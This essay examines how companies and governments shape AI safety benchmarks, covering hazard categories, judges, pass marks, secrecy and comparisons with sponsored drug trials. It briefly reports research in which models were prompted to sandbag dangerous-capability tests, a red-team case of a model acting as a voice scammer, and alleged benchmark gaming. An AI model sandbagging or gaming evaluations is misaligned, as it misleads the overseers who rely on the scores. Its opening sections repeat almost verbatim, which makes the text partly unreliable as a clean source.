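# Who writes AI safety benchmarks, and how company and government participation shapes what they measure

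## What a safety benchmark is and where its makers have choices

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to measure harmful behaviour or dangerous capability in an AI system. In the most common form, the items are prompts. A program sends the model hundreds or thousands of requests, many of them for things it should not help with, a grader marks each answer as acceptable or not, and the result is a percentage. Universities, non-profits, AI companies, industry consortia and state institutes write these tests, often together. Some of these organisations also build, buy or regulate the systems being tested, so they have a stake in the scores.

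*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics that represents some task or ability, and that a community of researchers has chosen as a shared framework for comparing models. Under this definition, a laboratory's set of prompts becomes a benchmark when other people agree to use it to compare systems. Its makers therefore need others to adopt it, including the companies whose models it will rank.

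Nobody can observe safety directly, so every benchmark measures stand-ins for it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and describe a proxy of a proxy, in which the makers turn an abstract harm into prompts and then turn the model's answers into a number. Halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks tie their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard, and the makers of the rest have to rely on their own judgement.

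### Capability tests, red teams and audits

A capability benchmark measures how well a model does a task, whereas a safety benchmark measures what harm the model could do. Yu and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is better than GPT-2 at nearly everything but may be less safe, because it can help design a weapon and GPT-2 cannot. The two kinds of benchmark overlap. A test of dangerous knowledge has the same form as an exam, except that a high score is the bad result. When a supposed safety score mostly tracks general ability, a developer can present a gain in capability as a gain in safety, which critics call safetywashing.

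Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails, and changing the attack along the way. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), of Microsoft's red team, insist in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that this differs from benchmarking, because benchmark datasets "measure preexisting notions of harm" while red teams look for new ones. In one operation, they got a language model to act as a scammer, then connected it to speech software so that it could talk to a victim. A list of prompts written before anyone had thought of that harm would not have tested for it.

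In practice, red-teaming and benchmarking overlap. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that the meaning of "red-teaming" is unsettled. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teams increasingly report attack success rates (the share of attacks that worked), and that people use those rates to rank systems. A red team's attacks become a benchmark once they are put in a fixed list. Still, 170 of the 210 benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues test only known risks with triggers fixed in advance.

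Unlike a benchmark, an audit examines an organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims against evidence. That evidence can include benchmark scores, but an auditor can also ask why the company ran one benchmark and dropped another, which nobody can learn from the score.

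### What the test is for

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of state AI institutes. It starts with the reason for testing, on the ground that the purpose shapes every later decision. A benchmark can help a buyer compare products, help researchers find failures worth fixing, or inform a regulator. Eriksson and colleagues list several places where the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks, including the accuracy and robustness duties for high-risk systems and the decision whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A company can also use a score to show that it complies with a rule, or to advertise. Eriksson and colleagues' review cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on ARC-AGI, a capability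 benchmark.

These aims conflict. If every major model passes, that may be the desired outcome for a compliance test, but a test meant for comparing products has become useless, or "saturated". Researchers would then want harder items, while a company that has just certified its product would want the items to stay the same. The aims also conflict over how to run the test. A fair product comparison seems to require the same prompts and settings for every model, but a regulator who wants to know the worst a model can do needs the prompts that work best on that model. The International Network therefore lets the degree of standardisation depend on the goal.

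An interested party therefore has a first opportunity before any item exists, in arguing for one aim over another.

### Six decisions

What follows is a list of openings. That someone could tilt a benchmark at a given step is no evidence that anyone has.

The makers first choose hazard categories, which are kinds of harm such as violent crime or privacy violations. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the standard for undesirable behaviour may come from regulation or company policy, and a benchmark built on one company's policy measures how well a model follows that policy. An interested party could propose dropping a category where its product does badly, or giving it less weight. Readers might not notice, since only 72 of 210 benchmarks explicitly identify the risks they don't cover, by Yu and colleagues' count.

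Take two invented systems and two categories.

| | Fails on violent-crime prompts | Fails on medical-advice prompts | Average, equal weights | Violent crime only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2% | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| System B | 6% | 8% | 7% | 6% |

B is safer than A when the categories have equal weights (7% against 11%), but A is safer when the medical category is left out (2% against 6%). The ranking reversed because the choice of hazards changed, not because anyone altered an item, an answer or a grade.

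Weights can do the same thing less visibly. If violent crime carries a share *w* of the total and medical advice the rest, then A's failure rate in per cent is 20 − 18*w* and B's is 8 − 2*w*. The rates are equal at *w* = 0.75, so a reader should prefer A if they think a violent-crime failure is more than three times as serious as a bad medical answer, and B if they put the ratio lower. I see no neutral value for *w*.

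## What a safety benchmark is and where its makers have choices

An AI safety benchmark measures harmful behaviour or dangerous capability in an AI system, using a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule. In the most common form, the items are prompts. A program sends the model hundreds or thousands of requests, many of them for things it should not help with. A grader marks each answer as acceptable or not, and the result is a percentage. Universities, non-profits, AI companies, industry consortia and state institutes write these tests, often together. Some of these organisations also build, buy or regulate the systems being tested, so they have a stake in the scores.

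*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics that represents some task or ability, and that a community of researchers has typically chosen as a shared framework for comparing models. A set of prompts used by one laboratory becomes a benchmark when other people agree to compare systems by it. Its makers therefore need others to adopt it, including the companies whose models it will rank.

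Nobody can observe safety directly, so every benchmark measures stand-ins for it. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and describes a "proxy of a proxy", in which the makers turn an abstract harm into prompts and then turn the model's answers into a number. Halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve people's exposure to harm. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly tie their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

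### Capability tests, red teams and audits

A safety benchmark measures what harm a model could do, whereas a capability benchmark measures how well it does a task. Yu and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is more coherent and knows more than GPT-2 but may be worse on safety, because it can help design a weapon and GPT-2 cannot. The two kinds of benchmark can overlap. A test of dangerous knowledge has the same form as a test of any other knowledge, but a high score is the bad result. When a supposed safety score mostly tracks general ability, a developer can present a gain in capability as a gain in safety, which critics call safetywashing.

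Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails, and changing the attack along the way. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's red team, argues that this differs from benchmarking because benchmark datasets "measure preexisting notions of harm", while red teams also explore unfamiliar ones. In one operation, the team got a language model to act as a scammer, then connected it to speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. A list of prompts written before anyone had thought of that harm would not have found it.

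In practice, red-teaming and benchmarking overlap. Feffer and Sinha (2024) found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that the term "red-teaming" has no settled meaning. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teams increasingly report attack success rates (the share of attacks that worked), and that people use those rates to rank systems. If the list of attacks is fixed, the exercise becomes a benchmark. Still, 170 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed test only known risks with triggers fixed in advance.

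An audit, unlike a benchmark, covers a whole organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Benchmark scores can be part of the evidence, but an auditor can also ask why the company ran one benchmark and dropped another, which the scores don't show.

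### What the test is for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of state AI institutes, published a guide for outside testers called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It starts with the reason for testing, on the ground that the purpose shapes every later decision. A benchmark can help buyers compare products or help researchers find failures worth fixing. It can also inform regulators. A review by Eriksson and colleagues lists several places where the EU AI Act gives benchmarks a role, including the accuracy and robustness duties for high-risk systems and the decision whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A company can use a score to show that it complies with a rule, or to advertise. The same review cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on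 ARC-AGI, a capability benchmark.

These aims can conflict. If every major model passes, that may be the desired outcome for a compliance test, but a test meant for comparing products has become useless (the field calls it saturated). Researchers would want harder items at once, whereas a company that has just certified its product would want the items to stay the same. The aims also conflict over how to run the test. Comparing products seems to require the same prompts and settings for every model, but a regulator who wants to know the worst a model can do needs the prompts that work best on that particular model. The International Network therefore lets the degree of standardisation depend on the goal.

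So an interested party has its first opportunity before any item exists, in arguing for one aim over another.

### Six decisions

What follows is a list of openings. That someone could tilt a benchmark at a given step is no evidence that anyone has.

The makers first choose hazard categories, which are kinds of harm such as violent crime or privacy violations. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the standard for undesirable behaviour may come from regulation or company policy, and a benchmark built on one company's policy will measure compliance with that policy. An interested party could propose leaving out a category in which its product does badly, or giving that category less weight. Readers might not notice, since Yu and colleagues found explicit statements of which risks are left uncovered in only 72 of 210 benchmarks.

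Take two invented systems and two categories.

| | Fails violent-crime prompts | Fails medical-advice prompts | Average, equal weights | Violent crime only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2% | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| System B | 6% | 8% | 7% | 6% |

With equal weights, B is safer than A, at 7% against 11%. Dropping the medical category reverses the ranking, with A at 2% and B at 6%. The reversal comes entirely from the choice of hazards, because the remaining items, answers and grades are the same.

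Changing the weights can have the same effect less visibly. If violent crime carries a share *w* of the total and medical advice the rest, then A's failure rate in per cent is 20 − 18*w* and B's is 8 − 2*w*. A's rate is lower only when *w* is above 0.75, so someone should prefer A only if they think a violent-crime failure is more than three times as serious as a bad medical answer. Equal weights treat the two failures as equally serious, which is also a judgment. There can be good reasons to drop a category. A benchmark for coding assistants, for example, might leave out medical advice because hardly anyone asks those assistants about their medication. But a company with a weak medical product could propose the same change for the same stated reason, and an outsider would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

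Weights could also reflect how often users meet each hazard, which changes the results for real systems. On a benchmark called AIR 2024, Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of prompts on sexual content (about 81%) and on violence and extremism (85%). Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by the category's share of a large collection of real chatbot conversations. By this estimate, failures on sexual content made up roughly 1.15% of all queries and failures on violence and extremism 0.12%, a tenfold gap. (These values come from the paper's appendix; a table in its main text attaches them to the wrong categories.) They warn that the conversation data has sampling biases, so the estimate gives the order of magnitude at most.

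Next, someone has to write the test items. One label can cover very different requests. Yu and colleagues cite work in which prompts under "violent wrongdoing" fell into separate clusters, such as planning an operation and playing a role in a story. A supplier who fills the category with blunt requests that safety training already covers will probably find low failure rates in every model. Disguised requests, or ones that build up over a long conversation, should be harder, but 143 of the 210 benchmarks rely on single exchanges. Suppliers don't need bad intent to choose blunt single prompts, since these also take the least work to write and grade.

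The third choice is the judge, which decides whether a model's answer counts as a failure. It may be a person, a simple search for phrases of refusal, or another AI model, called a judge model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the makers' success criteria, which can be pictured as an ideal expert's verdict, from the judge that approximates that verdict, often badly. The criteria can also be at fault. The researchers' deliberately silly example is a test that counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful, which is precise but has nothing to do with safety. A more realistic worry is a rule that treats every refusal as safe. Under that rule, a model that declines all medical questions gets a perfect medical score, and a company whose product refuses a lot has reason to favour the rule.

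Whoever writes the judge's instructions can also change which answers count as bad and which as merely clumsy, so the International Network wants automated grading checked against human verdicts on a representative sample. When Yu and colleagues did this for their own small mental-health benchmark, the judge model agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. They mostly disagreed where the expert had inferred an unstated meaning.

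Makers then choose the pass mark or grade. In the invented case, a limit of 10% on the two-category average passes B and fails A, and a limit of 15% passes both. Makers may also grade models against the failure rate of a reference model, as the industry-written benchmark AILuminate does. A reference model that fails often makes the others look good. Makers also choose how to count repeated attempts. If a harmful prompt gets through 5% of the time, a test with one attempt per prompt records a 5% failure rate, while a test that allows twenty independent attempts and counts any success records about 64%. Both rates are correct, and Chouldechova and colleagues treat the counting rule as part of defining what the test measures.

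At this step, most benchmarks leave out the severity of harm. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 use pass/fail proportions as their main or only metric, and 36 distinguish degrees of harm. Only 14 of those 36 give a principled reason for the degrees, citing earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies.

Fifth, the makers decide who sees the items. If they keep the test set hidden from developers, nobody can train a model on it. The US standards agency NIST recently launched an evaluation programme that works this way, which PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes as an attempt to get more objective results than public benchmarks give. But outsiders cannot look for errors in items they never see, and *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), favours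 publishing data and scripts so that others can reproduce the results. Partial secrecy may be the least fair option. The International Network notes that training on a benchmark's format alone, without its contents, can raise a score, so a company that helped to draft the items could have an edge over one that did not, even if it never copied a prompt.

Finally, someone decides whether to publish one figure or a breakdown by category, whether to name the systems, and whether to release the results right away or after the product launch. A single average of 11% would hide that system A fails one medical prompt in five. Brundage and colleagues report that when outside testers need non-public information, developers usually grant it through individual contracts and can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Much of what is published appears in system cards, where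 developers report the tests they ran on a model and choose which benchmarks to mention.

### Who can hold which role

A company or a government can take part as author, funder, supplier of data, committee member, test subject or user of the result. Authors have a say in all six decisions. A funder can shape the list of hazards and the terms of publication without writing any of the benchmark, and a data supplier affects the items even if it has no say in anything else. Committee members may settle the pass mark. Test subjects can grant or refuse access. Users of the result can quickly make a minor benchmark important, for example when a procurement office demands a certain grade.

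One company often has several of these roles at once. A consortium benchmark is a test that a group including companies writes for those companies' products, and a commissioned benchmark is one that an outside body builds with a company's money. A company that helped write or fund a benchmark may then run it on its own model, which is a first-party evaluation, and quote the score in its system card. A third-party evaluation is a test by a body that did not build the model, whether or not the developer pays for it, so the label does not show who funded the work or chose the hazards.

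Governments also mix roles, both in their own test centres and in the guidance they write. In January 2026 NIST's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, published a draft on how to run benchmark evaluations. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft draws on the centre's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading US AI organisations. It is meant for developers, among others, and NIST invited comments from any organisation with experience of such tests. AI companies could therefore contribute to the guidance, comment on it, apply it and have their models tested under it.

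A useful document of that kind would be hard to write without them, since few others have run as many tests on frontier models. Brundage and colleagues write that a developer's statements about its own model may draw on inside knowledge but lack the credibility of a party without conflicts of interest, while outsiders who have that credibility often lack the access to assess the risk.

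## Reasons to expect an effect, and what sponsored drug trials show

A company with inside knowledge of its models also has a reason to prefer tests that those models pass. Critics who expect this preference to influence benchmarks argue from three premises.

Premise 1: The makers of a safety benchmark choose among many designs, each of which they could defend.

Premise 2: A company gains from designs that its own products pass.

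Premise 3: Such gains influence the choices even when everyone acts in good faith.

A benchmark that companies help to write drifts towards covering harms that are cheap to test, that the companies have already mitigated, or that would embarrass them.

Benchmark makers clearly have latitude, since dropping one category made systems A and B swap places. But chance can shape their choices as easily as interest can. Eriksson and colleagues describe Lena, a photograph from the centrefold of a 1972 issue of Playboy that became central to computer-vision tests. On the most credible account, researchers used it because someone happened to walk in with the magazine when they needed a picture. An odd choice in a safety benchmark therefore doesn't by itself show whether it served anyone's interest, or whose.

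Eriksson and colleagues describe capability benchmarks as part of how companies market themselves to customers and investors. A good safety score can help with this too, as well as with compliance and procurement. On tests of dangerous capability, developers benefit from low scores, so they might be tempted to make their models underperform, which is called sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on dangerous-capability tests while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. The experiment shows that sandbagging is feasible, but it isn't evidence that any company has done it.

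A company also has a reason to want tests that catch its failures, though, because those that a test misses may turn up later in a lawsuit or a newspaper. It would also like its rivals to fail. If several competitors write a benchmark together, a design that favors one of them puts the others at a disadvantage, so they have a reason to object. Their interests coincide mainly on weaknesses they all share, so any distortion of a consortium benchmark should be easiest to find in how it treats those weaknesses.

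Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that the field lacks good benchmarks for copyright infringement, privacy and interpretability (how well people can understand a model's workings). Companies may have a reason to avoid testing for copyright infringement, since authors and publishers have sued several large developers over it. But the benchmarks that universities write on their own don't fill these gaps either, and an interpretability test threatens nobody's legal position, so all three may simply be hard to test.

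Some critics see the opposite interest. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) mentions a cynical reading of AI leaders' warnings, in which they stress or overstate the risks so that regulators will turn to their companies for guidance. A company with that plan would want benchmarks for spectacular dangers. If easy tests and alarming tests both count as signs of company influence, no benchmark could count against the theory, so testing it requires saying in advance which kind of benchmark would serve a particular company's interest.

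The premise about good faith matters most because it means that honest people can produce a slanted test. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, defend a version of it using the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice, meaning unintended harm that arises when many people follow accepted norms. They assume that most researchers and developers sincerely want good measures of safety. But they argue that whoever defines an influential benchmark also decides what other researchers work on and what counts as success, even though these decisions look merely technical.

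A safety benchmark could favor a company's models without anyone cheating. The company's engineers might propose the hazards they know best, for which they already have prompts, trained graders and a clear policy. Its models would do well on those hazards because the company has already worked on them.

Branford and Kraft go further and call the injustice avoidable, because well-funded labs could change the system and haven't. But most of their examples concern capability tests or language benchmarks in general, and they concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. They explain how a slant could arise without bad faith, but give no indication of how large it might be.

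The conclusion also combines three kinds of drift that need different evidence. Tests that take little effort appeal to everyone, including academics, so a benchmark full of simple prompts is weak evidence of company influence. The pull towards mitigated harms is more specific to companies, because a developer knows best what it has already fixed. Brand damage depends on how visible a harm is. A chatbot that produces a racial slur gives a journalist a screenshot, while one that gives thousands of people slightly wrong dosage advice may never make the news. The company therefore has reason to work on slurs first, and then to favour tests that include them. Slurs belong in a safety benchmark, so the evidence of drift would be the harms it leaves out, and a reader needs a list drawn up by someone other than the company to identify them.

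### The case for company participation

Eriksson and colleagues cite figures showing that industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and that companies now have far more computing power, valuable data and skilled staff than universities. This may endanger independent research, as they warn. It also means that outsiders who write a test for the strongest models without the developers' help must guess at a lot, including which attacks the developers have already tried.

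Companies also see what goes wrong in use because they have conversation logs and abuse reports, whereas outsiders such as Yu and colleagues have to work from biased samples of chats. Medicine offers an example of tests that miss what users need. Blagec and colleagues, whose work Eriksson and colleagues summarise, compared what clinicians said they wanted from AI with existing medical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks did not address those needs, and none covered the tasks that clinicians requested most urgently. People who write safety benchmarks without incident data could similarly miss real harms, even with the best intentions.

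A benchmark has to be used to have any effect, and company participation may make that more likely. Ott and colleagues found that only a small minority of 3,765 benchmarks came into wide use. A company that helped write a test understands it, probably has the software to run it, and can't easily dismiss the result as unfair. But a company may also adopt a test because it expects to pass. Both explanations could be true of the same benchmark, and adoption figures alone can't distinguish them.

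Companies can influence which benchmarks are adopted without helping to write a shared one. According to Eriksson and colleagues, researchers commonly introduce a new benchmark together with a new model, and if the model becomes popular, the benchmark may become a standard too. Companies would keep this influence even if they were barred from a drafting committee.

Academics who might write benchmarks instead aren't neutral either. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that academics, under pressure to publish fast, may care mainly about developing methods. Many also have company ties. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Still, this doesn't show that all interests are alike. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict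 of Interest*, an article on biomedical research, compares sponsorship to a megaphone. Everyone has interests that come from their background and career, but a sponsor's money amplifies one set of interests across many researchers at once.

Keeping companies out of drafting a test may not stop them from gaming it. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco compare AI evaluation with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. The carmaker's engineers had written software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Gasser and colleagues take this as a warning that evaluators and developers belong to one system, in which developers adapt to whatever the evaluators measure. But Volkswagen cheated on a regulator's test without needing a role in writing it, so the example is a better argument for checking how products behave outside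 the test than for excluding companies from drafting it.

A compromise would let companies supply incident data and technical advice but not vote on hazard categories or pass marks. This could keep most of the benefit of their participation, but companies may share less when they have no vote, and their advice about which items are realistic could still affect how hard the test is.

### What governments might want from a benchmark

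Officials also choose among defensible designs and have something to gain. Branford and Kraft call AI a "(geo)political lever" as well as a business. But neither they nor Gasser and colleagues measure how governments affect benchmarks, so the case for a government effect rests on motives.

One motive is national security. A testing centre that answers to security officials will probably put testing for weapons and cyberattacks ahead of testing for discrimination or bad medical advice. It may also be the best organisation to write the weapons and cyberattack tests, because it can use classified knowledge that universities and most companies lack.

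A government that restricts political speech could use a benchmark for content control by counting forbidden answers as unsafe. A model that accurately described a banned protest would then fail. Benchmarks from two countries could both have a category called "illegal content" but require opposite answers to the same prompt. A score might be a good measure of legal compliance in one country but useless to a buyer in the other.

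A government with an industrial policy has reasons to care which companies succeed. It could favour tests in the national language, pick a reference system that makes domestic models look good, or keep the requirements light so that local companies can sell sooner.

Gasser and colleagues describe a more ordinary motive that may matter just as much. Regulators want definite thresholds, and these are easiest to apply to a single number. But a single number can hide a serious weakness, as it did for system A. Gasser and colleagues also cite a NIST report of March 2026, which found that testing before release had grown more sophisticated while monitoring after release remained underdeveloped. A pass-or-fail test before launch fits an approval procedure well, even if most of the harm would appear only later.

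Unlike a company, an elected legislature has some authority to decide which harms a country should worry about most, so a benchmark isn't biased merely because it follows the legislature's priorities. This defence is weaker when a ministry sets the priorities without a vote, and weaker still when the ministry keeps the list of hazards secret.

### The Cochrane review and a later study

Medical researchers have studied the influence of funders since the mid-1990s, and their results are the nearest thing to data on the premise about good faith. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The reviewers collected not individual trials but papers that had already compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that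 had other funding. Their searches ran to 2015, and the review includes 75 papers, 27 of them new since the previous edition. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers compare more than 8,000 trials.

The review reports risk ratios, which divide the share of sponsored studies that have a given feature by the share of other studies that have it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

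| Feature | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy result favours the sponsor's product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusion favours the sponsor's product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Harms result favours the sponsor's product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

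If, for illustration, 50 of 100 independently funded trials favoured the drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 sponsored trials did. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The interval for harms is wide enough to allow a large effect in either direction. This weakens the comparison with AI, because safety benchmarks measure harm.

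The finding on risk of bias is the most useful one for benchmarks. Medical reviewers judge a trial with a checklist that includes how it assigned patients to treatments, whether it lost track of them, and whether it reported its outcomes selectively. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on these items. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment. The sponsored trials were therefore at least as sound by the usual standards, yet their results were still more favourable. The reviewers conclude that the standard checklist can't explain this industry bias. A benchmark whose choice of hazards suited its funder could likewise get full marks on a checklist that covered only documentation, statistics and code.

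A more innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, accounted for this by comparing trials of the same drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. In three trials with other funding, Effexor did better in one. Across double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved than when researchers tested it against the same comparators without the manufacturer. Oostrom also found that companies test better drugs and compare them with weaker ones, but the 49% difference excludes these effects because it holds the drugs constant.

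When Oostrom added unpublished trials, she found that most of this effect came from publication bias: trials were more likely to be published if the manufacturer's drug did well. The design features she could observe, such as dose, length and type of patient, explained little. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other transparency norms changed around the same time.

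In drug trials, the best-measured case, funders mainly influenced which results were published, and had much less influence on how the trials were designed. This partly undercuts the argument about benchmarks. If AI resembles drug trials, the first concern should be that companies choose which scores to publish.

Company-funded trials may favour the sponsor less often when other funders are involved. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding, among other trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 that companies funded alone (92%) and in 85 of the 106 that also had other funders (80%). The two groups roughly correspond to benchmarks that a company writes alone and benchmarks that it writes with outsiders. But the extra funders may not have caused the gap, because companies may choose to fund trials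 of their most promising drugs alone, and heavily cited trials are an unusual sample.

These findings do not lead people in the field to want to exclude companies. Oostrom cites estimates that industry funds 70% of trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. Drug Discovery News reports that she recommends requiring publication of all results, favourable or not, instead of removing sponsors.

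### Where the parallel holds and where it fails

In both drug trials and AI safety benchmarking, a company with expert knowledge helps test its own product, and outsiders rely on the result. The routes of influence are also similar. For drug trials, the Cochrane reviewers list the framing of questions, the design, conduct and analysis of a study, selective reporting, and spin, as Medical Xpress (2017) reported. A benchmark's makers frame the question when they pick hazard categories, and they settle much of the analysis when they choose a judge and a pass mark. Selective reporting and spin could appear in a system card.

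The parallel between drug trials and safety benchmarks is weakest on the most important point, which is who defines the outcome. Oostrom used standard outcomes from the medical literature, which a sponsor can't easily redefine for its own trial, whereas the makers of a safety benchmark decide what counts as harm. Her method also holds the drugs, comparators and outcome constant, but the corresponding choices in a benchmark are the ones that could shift its aims. Drug trials may therefore understate how much influence can enter through a benchmark's design.

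Competition also works differently in a consortium than in drug trials. Each sponsor of a drug trial can influence it in favor of its own product, and Oostrom's estimates were larger when she compared only company-funded trials with each other, where rival firms have opposing incentives. In a consortium, those rivals would sit on the same committee, where some of their influence might cancel out.

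A bad result should also be harder to hide when the benchmark is public, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the test for a tiny fraction of what a clinical trial costs. This protection disappears when the test set is private or the model is not yet public.

Medical researchers also have better records. Most trial reports declare their funding, and trials in one area are often similar enough to pool. The James Lind Library, a resource on the history of medical testing, describes a study in which Chan and colleagues compared 274 protocols that investigators had submitted to a Danish ethics committee with the published reports. The reports differed systematically from the protocols in ways that were related to statistical significance, yet the investigators denied suppressing anything. AI has no comparable archive of what benchmark makers first planned to measure. To repeat Oostrom's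 study for benchmarks, a researcher would need scores, including unpublished ones, for the same models on the same hazard from tests with different authors.

Research agendas may be a closer comparison than trial results for choosing what a benchmark measures. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes work by Fabbri and colleagues on projects sponsored by the food industry. Of these, 40% focused on lack of physical activity as a health risk and 10% on highly processed food. Exercise does matter for health, so each project could have been sound, but a food company would still prefer research on exercise. The AI equivalent might be a benchmark with many items about malicious users and few about harms from a product's ordinary design, such as emotional dependence. However, the two percentages don't show what the same researchers would have studied with other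 funding. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites studies for and against the claim that company ties skew academic agendas. Most of these studies rely on interviews, surveys or case studies, and researchers may not notice what influences their choices.

Hiscott makes a harsher comparison, arguing that AI companies could follow the tobacco industry, which for decades paid for research that cast doubt on the harms of smoking. She points to the profit motive and to companies' growing secrecy about their results, but admits that the analogy is limited because some AI leaders publicly stress the risks of what they build. Her argument rests on motive and opportunity. Her example of misconduct in AI, a report that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a benchmark, concerns gaming a test, not designing one.

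The evidence against the tobacco companies came from their own files. Over 70 million pages of internal documents became public after US court cases in the 1990s, according to *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of alcohol-industry funding. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study* says such documents made it possible to examine how the industry shaped research. No court has opened AI companies' files on benchmark design on a comparable scale.

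## Counts of who writes and funds safety benchmarks

Without the companies' files, researchers have to start from public records, the simplest of which is the list of authors and employers at the top of a paper. The fullest count based on these lists is *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), which reviews 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, with a cut-off date of 17 December 2024.

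### The SafetyPrompts review

The reviewers started with 44 datasets gathered from earlier work and their own knowledge of the field. In January 2024 they listed these on a website and advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, and other people suggested 51 more. The reviewers then searched the references of the papers behind all these datasets, and did the same for each new find, which added another 49. They didn't use an ordinary keyword search because searching for words like "safety" and "dataset" returns thousands of papers, yet misses tests for bias or toxic conversation that were never described with the word "safety".

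The reviewers included only text datasets that dealt with safety in a broad sense (including bias, harmful advice, power-seeking and moral values) and were free to download from GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites where researchers share code and data. They left out tests of code-writing models. Of the 144 datasets they included, 112 were made only for testing models.

The reviewers recorded 23 pieces of information for each dataset, including the authors' affiliations and sector (academia, industry or mixed). For 69 datasets (47.9%), all the authors worked at universities or non-profits. Another 45 (31.3%) had authors from both sectors, and 30 (20.8%) had only industry authors.

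Röttger and colleagues conclude that academic and non-profit organisations drive most of this work. But the same figures mean that 75 of the 144 datasets, or 52%, had at least one author at a company. Industry's share therefore depends on how the 45 mixed teams are counted, since company staff can be a small minority or a large majority of a mixed team. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mark a paper they cite as industry-affiliated if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work at one. Under that rule, industry's share of the datasets would fall roughly between 21% and 52%.

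The authors had 156 different affiliations, of which 101 (64.7%) appear on only one dataset. These organisations appear most often:

| University or non-profit | Datasets | Company | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | 15 | Meta | 13 |
| Allen Institute for AI | 15 | Anthropic | 9 |
| UC Berkeley | 14 | Microsoft | 7 |
| University of Washington | 13 | Google | 6 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 12 | Alibaba | 4 |

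A dataset counts once for every organisation among its authors, so these numbers overlap.

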